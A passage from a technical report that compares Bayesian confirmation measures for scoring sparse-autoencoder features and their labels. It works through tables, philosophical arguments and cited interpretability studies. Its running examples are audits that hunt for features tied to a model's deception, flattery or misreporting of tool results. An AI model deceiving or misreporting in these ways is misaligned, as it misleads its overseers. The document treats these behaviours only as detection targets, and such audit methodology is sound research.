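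Another approach starts from R and makes an allowance for frequent features. *ClasSAE* (2026) links the features of an SAE to classes of input. It proves that, in an idealised case where every input activates the same number of features, the best rule links a feature to a class when their pointwise mutual information exceeds a cutoff that falls as the feature's firing rate grows. A frequent feature can therefore be linked to a class when a rarer feature with a higher R is not. Some such allowance seems sensible, because a feature that fires on half of all inputs can at most double its firing rate within a class, so its R can't exceed 1 bit, while the R of a feature that fires on 1% of inputs can reach 6.6 bits.

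In many comparisons none of this matters. If two features both raise the probability of a behaviour, and one has the higher precision and at least as high a recall, all eight measures rank it first. To see why, we can write C as

C = p × recall × (1 − p/x),

which rises with both recall and precision. M and N rise with it because p is fixed. S is x − P(h|not-e), and the second term falls when either precision or recall rises. For a single behaviour, then, the measures can disagree only when one feature has the better precision and the other the better recall.

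### Checking a result with several scores

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, applied something close to Fitelson's first remedy. They selected features that were much more active on reasoning text than on other text, then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the features responded to the inserted words. Further tests on the remaining features found none that tracked reasoning itself.

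The team selected the features using Cohen's d, the difference between the average activations on the two kinds of text divided by their pooled standard deviation. Because these results might have depended on that choice of score, the team repeated the experiment for one of the 22 combinations with two other scores.

One of these was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reasoning text activates the feature more strongly than a randomly chosen text of the other kind, with ties counted as half. For features that are only on or off, ROC-AUC equals (1 + N)/2, so it ranks them as N does. The other score was the ratio of the feature's firing rates on the two kinds of text, with 0.01 added to each rate. Without the added 0.01, the logarithm of this ratio would be L.

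The conclusion held when the team ranked features by ROC-AUC or the frequency ratio instead. Of the top 100 features, 95 responded to inserted words under ROC-AUC and 96 under the frequency ratio. None in either list tracked reasoning, and all three lists, including the original, overlapped substantially.

Although one score behaves like N and another resembles L, this is weaker than a check across both groups of measures, because the added 0.01 favours frequent features. For the invented features above, it cuts A's ratio from 495 to 10.8 and B's from 79 to 40.3, which puts B first. Ma and colleagues also required every feature to have a ROC-AUC of at least 0.6, whichever score they ranked by. A feature can't reach 0.6 unless it fires in at least a fifth of the reasoning texts, so a rare but precise feature like A could not have appeared on any of the lists. The two new lists have the same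 mean Cohen's d (0.830) and the same mean ROC-AUC (0.667), which suggests that the filters left little room for the rankings to differ. The check does show that the result doesn't depend on how one ranks the fairly common features.

Other scores agree much less. *MoRFI* (2026) looks for features whose activity changes steadily across a series of versions of a model. The paper compares its selections with those from a simpler method, which ranks features by the difference in their average activity between the first and last versions. Every feature that MoRFI selected also differed in the expected direction, but the two methods shared only 18% to 41% of their selections when the lists were equally long.

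The disagreement affected the steering results. The researchers tested features that the simpler ranking had placed highest and MoRFI had rejected. Turning these features up or down improved accuracy for only 11% of them in a Llama model, 24% in a Gemma model and 33% in a Mistral model. All the tests used a single steering strength, so some features might have done better at another. Neither method is one of the eight measures, but the case shows that two scores can give a feature's association the same direction and still select mostly different features.

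### Ranking features across outputs

D, R, L and Z agree on how to rank features only when the base rate, p, is the same. Deception and flattery have different base rates, so the four measures can disagree when an audit compares its strongest feature for each.

| Change in the behaviour's probability | D | Z | R | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.85 | 3.17 |
| From 0.001 to 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 5.64 | 5.72 |
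| From 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.444 | 2.32 | 3.17 |
| From 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.900 | 0.14 | 3.46 |

Suppose that one feature raises the probability of a common behaviour from 0.5 to 0.9, and another raises the probability of a rare behaviour from 0.001 to 0.05. D and Z are higher for the first feature, while R and L are higher for the second. The measures don't always group this way. D and R are higher for a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 than for a rise from 0.9 to 0.99, while Z and L are higher for the rise from 0.9 to 0.99.

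L agrees with R in some cases and with Z in others because it is sensitive at both ends of the probability scale. When a behaviour is rare, its odds are almost the same as its probability, so L is close to R. When a behaviour is already likely, L depends mostly on how much the chance of it not occurring falls. In the last row this chance falls from 10% to 1%. Z is also high there, because the fall is nine-tenths of the largest possible, but R is low, since 0.99 is only 1.1 times 0.9. Researchers face a similar choice when they score a feature's effect on an output, because they can measure the effect on a probability or on its logarithm.

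Changing the set of transcripts also changes p, even if the feature and the behaviour stay the same. The first invented feature in this report raised the probability of deception from 0.2% to 9% in ordinary use and from 50% to 98% in a test set. Its D is higher in the test set (0.48 against 0.09), but its R is higher in ordinary use (5.5 against 1.0). L is 5.6 in both, because the feature fires in nearly the same share of deceptive transcripts in both settings, and in nearly the same share of honest ones.

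### Four pairs and eight orders

Crupi and colleagues constructed an example in which every measure gives a different ranking. The example gives probabilities for four pairs of evidence and hypothesis. We can treat the evidence in each pair as a feature and the hypothesis as a behaviour, and convert the probabilities into counts for 10,000 transcripts.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
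| Transcripts with the behaviour | 200 | 1,500 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| Transcripts in which the feature fires | 300 | 100 | 6,500 | 5,200 |
| Transcripts with both | 96 | 48 | 4,875 | 5,096 |
| Prior | 2% | 15% | 50% | 70% |
| Posterior | 32% | 48% | 75% | 98% |

These counts give the following scores. The original example uses the psychologist Lance Rips's measure G instead of Z, but the two are identical when the evidence is favourable, as it is in all four pairs.

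| Measure | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Order, strongest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.300 | 0.330 | 0.250 | 0.280 | 2, 1, 4, 3 |
| R | 4.00 | 1.68 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| L | 4.53 | 2.39 | 1.58 | 4.39 | 1, 4, 2, 3 |
| Z | 0.306 | 0.388 | 0.500 | 0.933 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| S | 0.309 | 0.333 | 0.714 | 0.583 | 3, 4, 2, 1 |
| N | 0.459 | 0.026 | 0.650 | 0.693 | 4, 3, 1, 2 |
| M | 0.450 | 0.022 | 0.325 | 0.208 | 1, 3, 4, 2 |
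| C | 0.0090 | 0.0033 | 0.1625 | 0.1456 | 3, 4, 1, 2 |

Each pair ranks first under at least one measure and last under at least one other. For any two pairs, the eight measures don't all rank the same one higher. R and Z rank the pairs in opposite orders, because R gives higher scores when the initial probability is low and Z gives higher scores when the final probability is close to 1.

C, M and N no longer rank the pairs the same way either. M divides C by p, and N divides it by p(1 − p), so both can change the order when p varies between pairs. Pair 1 ranks third under C but first under M because its behaviour is the rarest. In pair 3, where the feature fires in 65% of transcripts, S is nearly three times D.

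Crupi and colleagues chose these numbers to produce disagreement, so we can't infer from the example how often the measures will disagree about real features. But the numbers aren't unusual, and an audit that covers several behaviours could easily include base rates as different as 2% and 70%.

### Which comparisons can reverse

Some comparisons of a single feature's support for different behaviours don't depend on the choice of measure. Suppose a feature fires in 60% of deceptive transcripts and 5% of the others, and in 40% of flattering transcripts and 10% of the others. It fires more often in deceptive transcripts than in flattering ones, and less often in non-deceptive transcripts than in non-flattering ones. All eight measures then rank its support for deception above its support for flattery. This follows from the weak law of likelihood, which Brössel treats as common ground among Bayesians.

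Two ordinally equivalent measures can lead to different conclusions if someone uses more than the order of the scores. Vassend (2017), in *Confirmation and the ordinal equivalence thesis*, argues that ordinal equivalence isn't enough to establish that evidence substantially favours one hypothesis over another. For example, the gap between features A and B looks large on L (8.95 and 6.31) but small on Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure (0.996 and 0.975).

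Vassend makes the same point about conclusions drawn from expected values, and it also applies to ordinary averages. For example, one feature might multiply the probability of one behaviour by 16 and leave that of a second behaviour unchanged, while another feature multiplies both probabilities by 6. The first feature has the higher average ratio, 8.5 against 6, but the lower average base-2 logarithm of the ratios, 2 against 2.58.

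The checklist below covers the eight measures. "Same set" means that the features are compared on the same transcripts.

| Comparison | Can a change of measure reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Whether a feature's firing raises or lowers the probability of a behaviour | No |
| Two features that raise the probability of one behaviour, same set, where one has higher precision and at least as high a recall | No |
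| Two features that raise the probability of one behaviour, same set, where one has higher precision and the other higher recall | Not within D, R, L and Z, and not within C, M and N, but possibly between these groups. S can depart from D only if the precisions differ by less than the base rate |
| One feature and two behaviours, same set, where the feature fires more often when the first behaviour is present than when the second is, and less often when the first is absent than when the second is | No |
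| Different features for behaviours with different base rates | Yes, even within D, R, L and Z |
| One feature and one behaviour in two sets with different base rates | Yes |
| Claims that support is "twice as strong" or "substantially stronger", and comparisons of average scores | Yes, even between ordinally equivalent measures |

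## Arguments for preferring one measure

If one of the eight measures were correct, an auditor could use it and ignore the others' rankings. Philosophers who believe that one is correct usually name a property that any measure of support should have, then check which candidates have it. Below, c(h, e) is the support that evidence e gives to hypothesis h, according to the measure being tested.

### Principles that single out a measure

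The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents several theorems that start from two background principles. The first, formality, is that c(h, e) depends only on P(h and e), P(h) and P(e). For a feature and an output, these fix the proportions in all four cells of the table of counts, so nothing else about the feature may affect its score. The second, final probability, is the rule behind the ravens argument. It requires c(h, e1) to be greater than c(h, e2) exactly when P(h|e1) is greater than P(h|e2). If two features are scored as evidence for the same output, the more precise one must score higher.

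As the previous section showed, C, M, N and S break the second principle. Most of the literature is about choosing among the other four, D, R, L and Z. The choice matters when the hypotheses differ, for example when a researcher compares several behaviours or several possible labels for one feature.

Whether to reject C, M, N and S depends partly on how "incremental" is defined. In *Unfolding the grammar of Bayesian confirmation*, Festa and Cevolani (2017) define an incremental measure as one that satisfies final probability and two other basic axioms, and they acknowledge that other authors use the term more loosely. On their definition, N measures something other than the increase in probability, rather than measuring that increase badly. The axioms also leave much open, since Festa and Cevolani construct a measure that satisfies all three but violates the weak law of likelihood, which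 many Bayesians consider beyond dispute.

Given formality and final probability, each row of the next table leaves only one measure, along with those ordinally equivalent to it.

| Added principle | Formal statement | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Disjunction of alternatives | If h1 and h2 can't both be true, c(h1 or h2, e) > c(h1, e) exactly when P(h2\|e) > P(h2) | D |
| Law of likelihood | c(h1, e) > c(h2, e) exactly when P(e\|h1) > P(e\|h2) | R |
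| Modularity | If learning e2 changes neither P(e1\|h) nor P(e1\|not-h), it doesn't change c(h, e1) | L |
| Contraposition of confirmation and commutativity of disconfirmation | If e supports h, c(h, e) = c(not-e, not-h). If e counts against h, c(h, e) = c(e, h) | Z |

According to the disjunction principle, adding an alternative to a hypothesis should increase its support exactly when the evidence favours the added alternative. D satisfies this principle because its value for "A or B" is the sum of its values for A and B when the two are incompatible. Suppose that when a feature fires, the share of answers that are lies rises from 10% to 30%, and the share that evade the question rises from 10% to 15%. D is 0.20 for lying and 0.25 for "lying or evading". But adding evasion lowers R from 1.58 to 1.17 and L from 1.95 to 1.71, although the feature made evasion more likely too. Z can rise when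 the added alternative has no support. If the evasion rate had stayed at 10%, adding evasion would still have raised Z from 0.22 to 0.25. A researcher who merges categories of output can therefore change R, L and Z in ways that have little to do with the feature.

Under the law of likelihood, evidence favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable. If a feature fires in 60% of lying answers and 50% of evasive ones, its firing supports lying more strongly than evasion, no matter how common lying and evasion are or how often the feature fires elsewhere. R satisfies the law because it is the logarithm of P(e|h)/P(e), and P(e) is the same for both hypotheses.

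Modularity concerns evidence that arrives in pieces. Suppose two features are each nine times as likely to fire on a deceptive answer as on an honest one, and they fire independently of each other within each group. If 1% of answers are deceptive, whichever firing we learn about first raises the probability of deception to 8.3%, and the second raises it to 45%. L is the same for both firings, but D is 0.07 for the first and 0.37 for the second.

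The pair of principles for Z comes from logic. If every jack is a face card, then any card that isn't a face card isn't a jack. If being an ace rules out being a face card, then being a face card equally rules out being an ace. Applied to features, contraposition says that firing supports deception exactly as strongly as honesty supports silence. Commutativity says that when firing counts against deception, deception counts equally against firing. We can check contraposition by rewriting Z for favourable evidence:

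Z = 1 − P(not-h and e)/[P(not-h)P(e)].

When e supports h, swapping e with not-h leaves Z unchanged. Z is also the proportion by which a feature reduces false alarms compared with one that fires as often but at random. The invented feature that fired in 180 of 10,000 transcripts had 100 false alarms, while a random one would have had 178.2 on average. The reduction is about 44%, which matches the Z of 0.439.

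These theorems, from sources dating from the 1980s to a 2021 handbook chapter by Arthur Merin, make the disagreement precise but don't resolve it. Given the background principles, disjunction, the law of likelihood and modularity are incompatible with one another. Someone who doubts that L is correct will doubt modularity for the same reason.

### Symmetries

Eells and Fitelson (2002), in *Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support*, hoped to narrow the field with simpler questions. Does evidence support a hypothesis as strongly as the absence of that evidence counts against it? Does e support h as strongly as h supports e? Their main example is whether drawing the seven of spades shows that a card is black. Crupi and colleagues make the same point with a jack and a face card, which gives these values for a standard deck (R and L are in base 2):

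| | D | R | L | Z | S | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jack" as evidence for "face card" | 0.77 | 2.12 | Infinite | 1 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| "Not a jack" as evidence for "face card" | −0.06 | −0.47 | −0.58 | −0.28 | −0.83 | −0.06 |
| "Face card" as evidence for "jack" | 0.26 | 2.12 | 2.58 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

Drawing a jack proves that the card is a face card, while learning that it isn't a jack lowers the probability of a face card only from 23% to 17%. So c(h, e) should not in general equal −c(h, not-e), but S, C, M and N always make them equal. c(h, e) also shouldn't in general equal c(e, h), because learning that the card is a face card raises the probability of a jack only to one third. R and C always make these two equal.

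S is misleading as a measure of what a rare feature's silence adds. The firing of feature A from the previous section raised the probability of bad behaviour from 1% to 83%, but its silence lowered it only from 1% to 0.9%. S is 0.824 for the firing and −0.824 for the silence, even though an auditor learns almost nothing from the silence.

Eells and Fitelson accept one symmetry, that evidence should support h exactly as much as it counts against not-h, because there is "only so much credence to pass around" and whatever h gains, not-h must lose. R violates this symmetry. If a feature raises the probability of a deceptive answer from 50% to 98%, R is 0.97 for "deceptive" and −4.64 for "honest", so the size of R depends on which label the researcher scores.

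D and L were the only measures that passed all of these tests. Z, which Crupi and colleagues proposed five years later, passes them too. Eells and Fitelson admit that they have no definitive argument for the symmetry they accept, only a lack of counterexamples. They also note that C's symmetries may be desirable in a measure of mutual dependence. Such a measure would suit a researcher looking for pairs of features that fire together, where neither feature is the evidence or the hypothesis.

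### R and the strength of a hypothesis

Peter Milne (1996) proved that R is the only function that meets five constraints, and called it "the one true measure of confirmation". But Huber (2008) showed in *Milne's Argument for the Log-Ratio Measure* that a slight variation of the same argument yields L. Milne's proof therefore favours R only to the extent that the exact wording of his constraints is persuasive.

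The main objection to R is that it does not depend on how much a hypothesis claims. Roche (2014), in *A Note on Confirmation and Matthew Properties*, shows this by rewriting the measures in terms of the prior and a quantity Q, which is P(e|h)/P(e), the hypothesis's success in predicting the evidence. R is just the logarithm of Q, while D is P(h) × (Q − 1), so D also depends on the prior. Suppose that a feature's firing doubles the probability of two behaviours, one from 1% to 2% and the other from 40% to 80%. R is 1 for both. D is 0.01 for the first and 0.40 for the second, L is 1.01 and 2.58, and Z is 0.01 and 0.67. The feature's firing removes two thirds of the doubt that the second behaviour will occur, but almost none of the doubt about the first.

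This is also why R gave "deception" and "deception on Tuesdays" equal support earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some consensus that the objections to R are compelling and keeps only D, L and Z as candidates.

R's defenders can answer that a measure of evidence should leave out the prior. Likelihoodists hold that evidence can only favour one hypothesis over another, according to how well each predicts it. To calculate L, we need P(e|not-h), but "not deceptive" covers honest answers, refusals, fiction and much else, so the feature's firing rate across them depends on how common each one is. To rank two behaviours by R, we need only the firing rate in each. This supports using R to compare two hypotheses, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a feature is strong evidence for deception, because the only alternative in that case is "not deceptive".

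### The case for L

Good's argument for the weight of evidence assumes that support depends only on the feature's firing rates with and without the output, and that the prior and the support together determine the posterior. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the firing rates. If two features had equal support but different ratios, the same prior would lead to different posteriors, which contradicts the second assumption. So support must be a function of that ratio, and L is the natural choice.

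The first premise already assumes that the measure should not depend on the base rate. That is reasonable if the goal is to describe a property of the feature that stays the same across sets of transcripts with different base rates, as long as the firing rates also stay the same. But someone who wants to know how much the probability changed has no reason to accept the premise.

In *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity* (2014), Vassend gives another argument for the log-likelihood ratio, L, using a distinction between scales from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. An ordinal scale gives only an order. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal gaps also represent equal differences. Vassend argues that a measure of support must meet certain conditions to have at least an interval scale, and that only L meets them. An auditor who only ranks features doesn't need an interval scale.

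Other philosophers have argued for L by eliminating its rivals. Roche, in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure*, reconstructs two such arguments, one by José Zalabardo and one by David Glass and Mark McCartney. Both begin with a pair of cases from George Schlesinger. In one, an inspection reveals a flaw in an aircraft, raising the probability that it will crash on a given flight from one in a billion to one in a hundred. In the other, bad weather raises a soldier's risk of dying in a glider landing from 26% to 27%. D is about 0.01 in both cases, but the inspection seems to provide much stronger support, which counts against D. The final probability condition eliminates N and S.

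The last step compares two hypotheses. If the evidence is equally probable under h1 and h2, but less probable when h1 is false than when h2 is false, it should support h1 more. For example, a feature might fire in 60% of deceptive answers and 60% of flattering ones, but less often outside deception than outside flattery. R fails because it gives both behaviours the same support. Z passes when the evidence is favourable and fails when it is unfavourable. That leaves only L, which needs a small repair because, as Roche points out, it breaks the rule when both hypotheses make the evidence impossible.

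The aircraft example supports L less than it seems to. People are probably impressed that the risk became ten million times larger, which would favour R. Glass and McCartney noticed this tension. In their modified example, one hypothesis rises from 67% to 99% and another from 10% to 76%. The second has a much larger relative increase, but L is higher for the first.

Roche's own objection to L concerns what "increase in probability" means. The phrase has four senses, because we can compare the posterior with the prior or with P(h|not-e), and we can measure the gap in absolute terms or relative to the largest gap possible. D measures the absolute gap from the prior, S the absolute gap from P(h|not-e), Z the relative gap from the prior, and a variant of Z the relative gap from P(h|not-e). Roche finds that L fits none of these senses. In one of his examples, the probability rises from 1% to 99%.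 In another, it rises from about 0.4 in a million to 1%, so the hypothesis is still almost certainly false, yet L is higher (14.5 against 13.3 in base 2).

Roche allows that L may capture another sense of confirmation, such as how well the evidence tracks whether the hypothesis is true. A ratio of firing rates plausibly measures this for a feature. A claim such as "the feature strongly raises the probability of deception" should therefore not rest on L alone.

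### Logicality and continuity

Carnap hoped that a theory of support would extend deductive logic to arguments that fall short of proof. Fitelson takes this to require logicality, which means that c(h, e) must be at its maximum when e implies h and at its minimum when e implies not-h. By this standard, if a feature fires only when the model produces a certain output, its firing must get the highest possible score as evidence for that output, however common the output is.

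D can give inconclusive evidence a higher score than conclusive evidence. A feature that raises the probability of a common behaviour from 70% to 100% has a D of 0.30. A feature that raises the probability of a rare behaviour from 1% to 60% has a D of 0.59, even though the behaviour is absent in 40% of the cases where the feature is active. The first feature has the highest possible values of Z (1) and L (infinity). A defender of D can reply that the first feature could not raise the probability by much, since the behaviour was already likely. This reply is sound if we are measuring a change in probability, but it is irrelevant if we are measuring closeness to proof.

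Huber, whom the encyclopedia lists as a defender of D, starts from the purpose of the whole exercise. Why should anyone want well-supported hypotheses? His answer is that they should lead us to hypotheses that are true and also informative. He measures the informativeness of h as P(not-h), because a hypothesis says more when it rules out more. From this he derives a condition called continuity. Brössel gives a slightly weaker version:

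For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, if P(not-h1) ≥ P(not-h2) + ε, P(h1|e) ≥ P(h2|e) − δ and P(h1|e) > 0, then c(h1, e) > c(h2, e).

By continuity, a hypothesis that is clearly more informative than another should have more support as long as it is almost as probable. The same applies to feature labels. Suppose that a feature's firing raises the probability that the model misreports a tool's result from 20% to 99%, and the probability that it used a tool at all from 80% to 99.99%. "Misreports a tool's result" should then have more support, because it is nearly as certain and much more specific. It scores higher on D (0.79 against 0.20), but "used a tool" scores higher on L (11.3 against 8.6) and Z (0.9995 against 0.9875). Moving the two posteriors closer together doesn't remove the problem, because a label that is almost certain to apply can push L and Z towards their maximum.

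Six of the eight measures do as well as D on continuity, so continuity alone is no reason to prefer D to R, for example. Huber also conceded that incremental support doesn't always lead to informative truths.

Brössel proved that no measure can satisfy both logicality and continuity. The proof uses one case, in which e implies both h1 and h2, and h1 is more informative. Logicality requires both hypotheses to have the maximum support, and therefore equal support. But P(h1|e) and P(h2|e) are both 1, so the hypotheses are equally probable given e, and continuity requires the more informative one, h1, to have more support.

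We can construct the same case with a feature. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 transcripts contain a lie, and that 100 of those 1,000 contain a lie about a tool's result. A feature fires in some of those 100 and in no others. When it fires, both "lies" and "lies about a tool's result" are certain to apply. L and Z therefore score the two labels equally, while D gives 0.90 to the broad label and 0.99 to the narrow one.

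Brössel's table, with repeated entries merged, compares the eight measures against a set of requirements. The first two rows concern irrelevant conjunctions, such as "deception on Tuesdays".

| Requirement | D | R | L | Z | S | N | M | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an irrelevant claim weakens support | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adding an irrelevant claim weakens counter-support | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
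| Final probability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Logicality | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Continuity | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last entries for R and M hold when the evidence is favourable. They can fail when both posteriors are close to zero, because tiny differences between the posteriors then have a large effect on R and M.

D lacks only logicality, and L lacks only continuity. A philosopher who wants a single measure that makes as many of the arguments valid as possible must therefore give up either the link to deductive logic, by choosing D, or Huber's account of what support is for, by choosing L. D had validated all seven arguments on Fitelson's earlier list, so Brössel's result removed the strongest reason for thinking that the literature had already settled on D.

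### The case for Z

Crupi and colleagues take the link to logic further than Fitelson does. Swapping e with h, negating either or both, or combining these operations gives seven symmetries. They argue that a measure should obey each symmetry exactly when proof and refutation obey it, and they judge favourable and unfavourable evidence separately. This gives fourteen conditions, six requiring a symmetry to hold and eight requiring it to fail. Z is the only one of the eight measures that meets all fourteen.

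An example with two card readers, each right 95% of the time, shows L's failure. One reports whether a card is an ace, and the other whether it is a face card. If one reader says "ace" and the other "face card", the reports nearly contradict each other. Crupi and colleagues see no reason why either report should count more heavily against the other. We calculate that Z is −0.47 in both directions. When "ace" is evidence against "face card", L is −1.13 and D is −0.12. In reverse, L is −1.00 and D is −0.06. This intuition is much less firm than the one about the jack. A defender of D could say that the "face card" report was more probable to begin with (26% against 12%), so it had more probability to lose.

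Z also has a weakness that L and D avoid. When evidence is unfavourable, Z equals P(h|e)/P(h) − 1, which ranks hypotheses as R does, so adding an irrelevant claim to a hypothesis leaves Z unchanged. If a feature's firing halves the probability of deception and is unrelated to the day of the week, Z is −0.5 both for "deception" and for "deception on Tuesdays". Crupi and Tentori considered a requirement that would rule this out and decided not to endorse it. If they are right, the second row of Brössel's table is not a fault in Z.

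Z is still debated. The encyclopedia's August 2025 revision keeps it as a candidate beside D and L, and cites two 2021 papers on its properties and limitations, Igor Douven's *Tracking Confirmation* and Fitelson's *A Problem for Confirmation Measure Z*.

Crupi and colleagues compared the measures with people's judgements by reanalysing an earlier psychology experiment. For each of 26 people, the experimenters had secretly chosen one of two urns at random. Urn A held 30 black and 10 white balls, and urn B held 15 black and 25 white. Each person watched ten draws without replacement and judged after each one how strongly it supported A and how strongly it supported B. Crupi and colleagues calculated each measure's values from the known contents of the urns and correlated them with each person's judgements.

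| Measure | Average correlation, urn A | Average correlation, urn B |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.756 | 0.775 |
| L | 0.740 | 0.754 |
| N | 0.730 | 0.745 |
| M | 0.628 | 0.588 |
| R | 0.619 | 0.557 |
| S | 0.594 | 0.613 |
| C | 0.586 | 0.605 |
| D | 0.573 | 0.589 |
| Posterior probability | 0.488 | 0.508 |

Participants' judgements followed the better measures of support much more closely than they followed the posterior, so the participants distinguished support from probability. Z predicted the judgements only slightly better than L. The difference was not statistically significant for urn A and was borderline for urn B, although Z predicted better than L for 18 of the 26 participants in both cases.

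The experiment can't establish which measure is correct. People often misjudge probabilities, as the doctors in the breast cancer study did, and a formula that matched their judgements perfectly would reproduce their mistakes. Crupi and colleagues accept that people often depart from Bayesian rules and do not claim that anyone calculates Z in their head. If close fit were decisive, N would also be a better measure than D, which few of the philosophers who accept final probability would agree to. An ordinary correlation also depends on the spacing of a measure's values as well as their order, so the logarithmic version of L would probably have had a different correlation from Kemeny and Oppenheim's version, which the team tested.

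### One correct measure or several

Most philosophers in this debate have been monists, who hold that only one measure is correct. Joyce, Daniel Steel and others are pluralists, who think more than one is useful.

Hájek and Joyce illustrate the difference between D and S with a town of 990 Baptists, 2 Catholics and 8 Buddhists. We pick a resident called Ellen at random and consider the hypothesis that she is not a Buddhist. Learning that she is a Baptist would make this certain, as would learning that she is a Catholic, so D is 0.008 for both. But if Ellen is not a Baptist, the probability that she isn't a Buddhist falls to 20%, while if she is not a Catholic, it stays above 99%. S is therefore 0.8 for "Baptist" and 0.008 for "Catholic". Hájek and Joyce see no conflict, because D measures how much we gain by learning the fact and S measures how much our view of the hypothesis depends on whether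 the fact is true.

The same example works if the 1,000 residents are transcripts and the eight Buddhists are the dishonest ones. Suppose one feature fires in 990 honest transcripts and another in 2, and neither fires in a dishonest transcript. Either feature is an equally good sign that a transcript it fires in is honest, but the first is far better for finding the dishonest transcripts, because only ten transcripts remain to be read once those it fires in are excluded. The pluralist account is more convincing here, because a monist would have to say that either D or S gives the wrong answer, when both answers are useful.

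Carnap split the concept of support into firmness and relevance. Eagle (2023) still uses that division in *Probability and Inductive Logic*. Pluralists propose to divide relevance further.

Brössel finds pluralism attractive but argues that pluralists must do more than say that every measure captures something. They must show that a complete theory needs at least two measures, and they must give criteria that exclude measures we have no use for. Without such criteria, pluralists would have to accept any formula with the right sign.

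Logicality and continuity conflict, but each suits a different question about features. A researcher who asks whether a firing proves that an output occurred needs logicality, because a detector that is sometimes wrong shouldn't score higher than one that never is. A researcher who is choosing between labels needs something like continuity, because otherwise "produces text" will score at least as high as any informative label. Brössel's proof shows that one measure can't serve both purposes, but L or Z can serve the first and D the second. The choice of measure is then justified by a question that someone needs to answer, and the researcher has to state that question before looking at the scores. Otherwise pluralism would let anyone defend a preferred ranking by finding a measure that produces it.

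## Scoring what a feature responds to

The score researchers publish for a feature is very often a score for its label. The hypothesis h is then "the text fits the label". Someone labelling a feature has many candidate labels for it, whereas an auditor looking for misconduct has many candidate features for one behaviour. This difference changes which measures agree with one another.

### How a feature gets its label

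SAEs typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many for people to read through. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models now do most of the labelling and checking. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, uses the following version of this process.

1. Run the model on 2 million tokens of text and collect passages on which the feature fires. Some are the passages with the strongest activation, and the rest come from a random sample that favours strong activation.
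2. Mark the words on which the feature fires, show the passages to a language model, and ask it for a description. This is the label.
3. Give the label to a language model acting as a judge, along with 14 new, unmarked passages, and ask which of them would activate the feature. The feature fires strongly in two of the passages and more variably in another two. The other ten are random.
4. Compare the judge's predictions with what the feature did. The "automated interpretability score" is the share of correct predictions.

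Nobody has a list of correct labels to check the results against. Kim and colleagues point out that different scores can conflict for the same label, leaving users unsure which to trust.

### A label can be right in one direction only

Precision measures how often the concept is present when the feature fires, and recall measures how often the feature fires when the concept is present. Suppose a feature fires in 100 of 10,000 texts and has two candidate labels.

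| | "Deception" | "Promises of easy money" | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that fit the label | 1,000 | 100 | |
| Texts that fit it and activate the feature | 98 | 80 | |
| Precision | 98% | 80% | Deception |
| D | 0.880 | 0.790 | Deception |
| S | 0.889 | 0.798 | Deception |
| C | 0.0088 | 0.0079 | Deception |
| L | 8.78 | 8.63 | Deception |
| Z | 0.978 | 0.798 | Deception |
| Recall | 9.8% | 80% | Easy money |
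| R | 3.29 | 6.32 | Easy money |
| M | 0.088 | 0.790 | Easy money |
| N | 0.098 | 0.798 | Easy money |
| Phi | 0.295 | 0.798 | Easy money |

The label "deception" is almost always accurate when the feature fires on a text. But the feature misses 902 of the 1,000 deceptive texts, so the label would badly mislead someone who assumed a text was honest when it doesn't fire.

Part of this pattern holds for any feature. A feature's firing rate, q = P(e), is the same for every label. Since D = C/q and S = C/[q(1 − q)], D, S and C always rank one feature's labels identically. R = log(recall/q) and M = recall − q, so both rank labels by recall alone. D and R always agree when an auditor ranks many features for one behaviour, but they can disagree when an auditor ranks many labels for one feature. R's weakness here is that it gives its highest possible score to a label that fits only one text, as long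 as the feature fires on that text.

### Two sanity checks

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put the evaluations used in 19 earlier studies into one framework. Each evaluation compares how strongly the neuron or feature activated on each input with how well the label fits that input. The evaluations differ in the formula used for the comparison, the set of inputs, the size of an input (a word, a pixel or a whole text), and the source of the judgements about fit (people, an existing labelled dataset, a language model, or a model that writes new inputs to match the label). Many of the studies gave no reason for their choice of formula.

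The paper's motivating example has six photographs, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires only on the first three. Its precision is perfect for "pet" but also for "animal". Its recall is perfect for "pet" but also for "dog" and for "cat". The Jaccard similarity, which the paper calls intersection over union (IoU), is perfect only for "pet". (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names "precision" and "recall", because they treat the label as a prediction of the firing. The names here treat the firing as a prediction of the concept.)

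The two tests generalize this example. The missing labels test randomly removes a correct label from half of the inputs it applies to, making it too narrow. The extra labels test adds the label to random inputs until it applies to twice as many, making it too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues counted how often each score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, using real neurons and other units from vision and language models. They also simulated neurons that perfectly matched concepts with frequencies from about 50% down to 0.01%. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of the units in every test. The percentages below are for the real units.

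| Score | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when labels are extra | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
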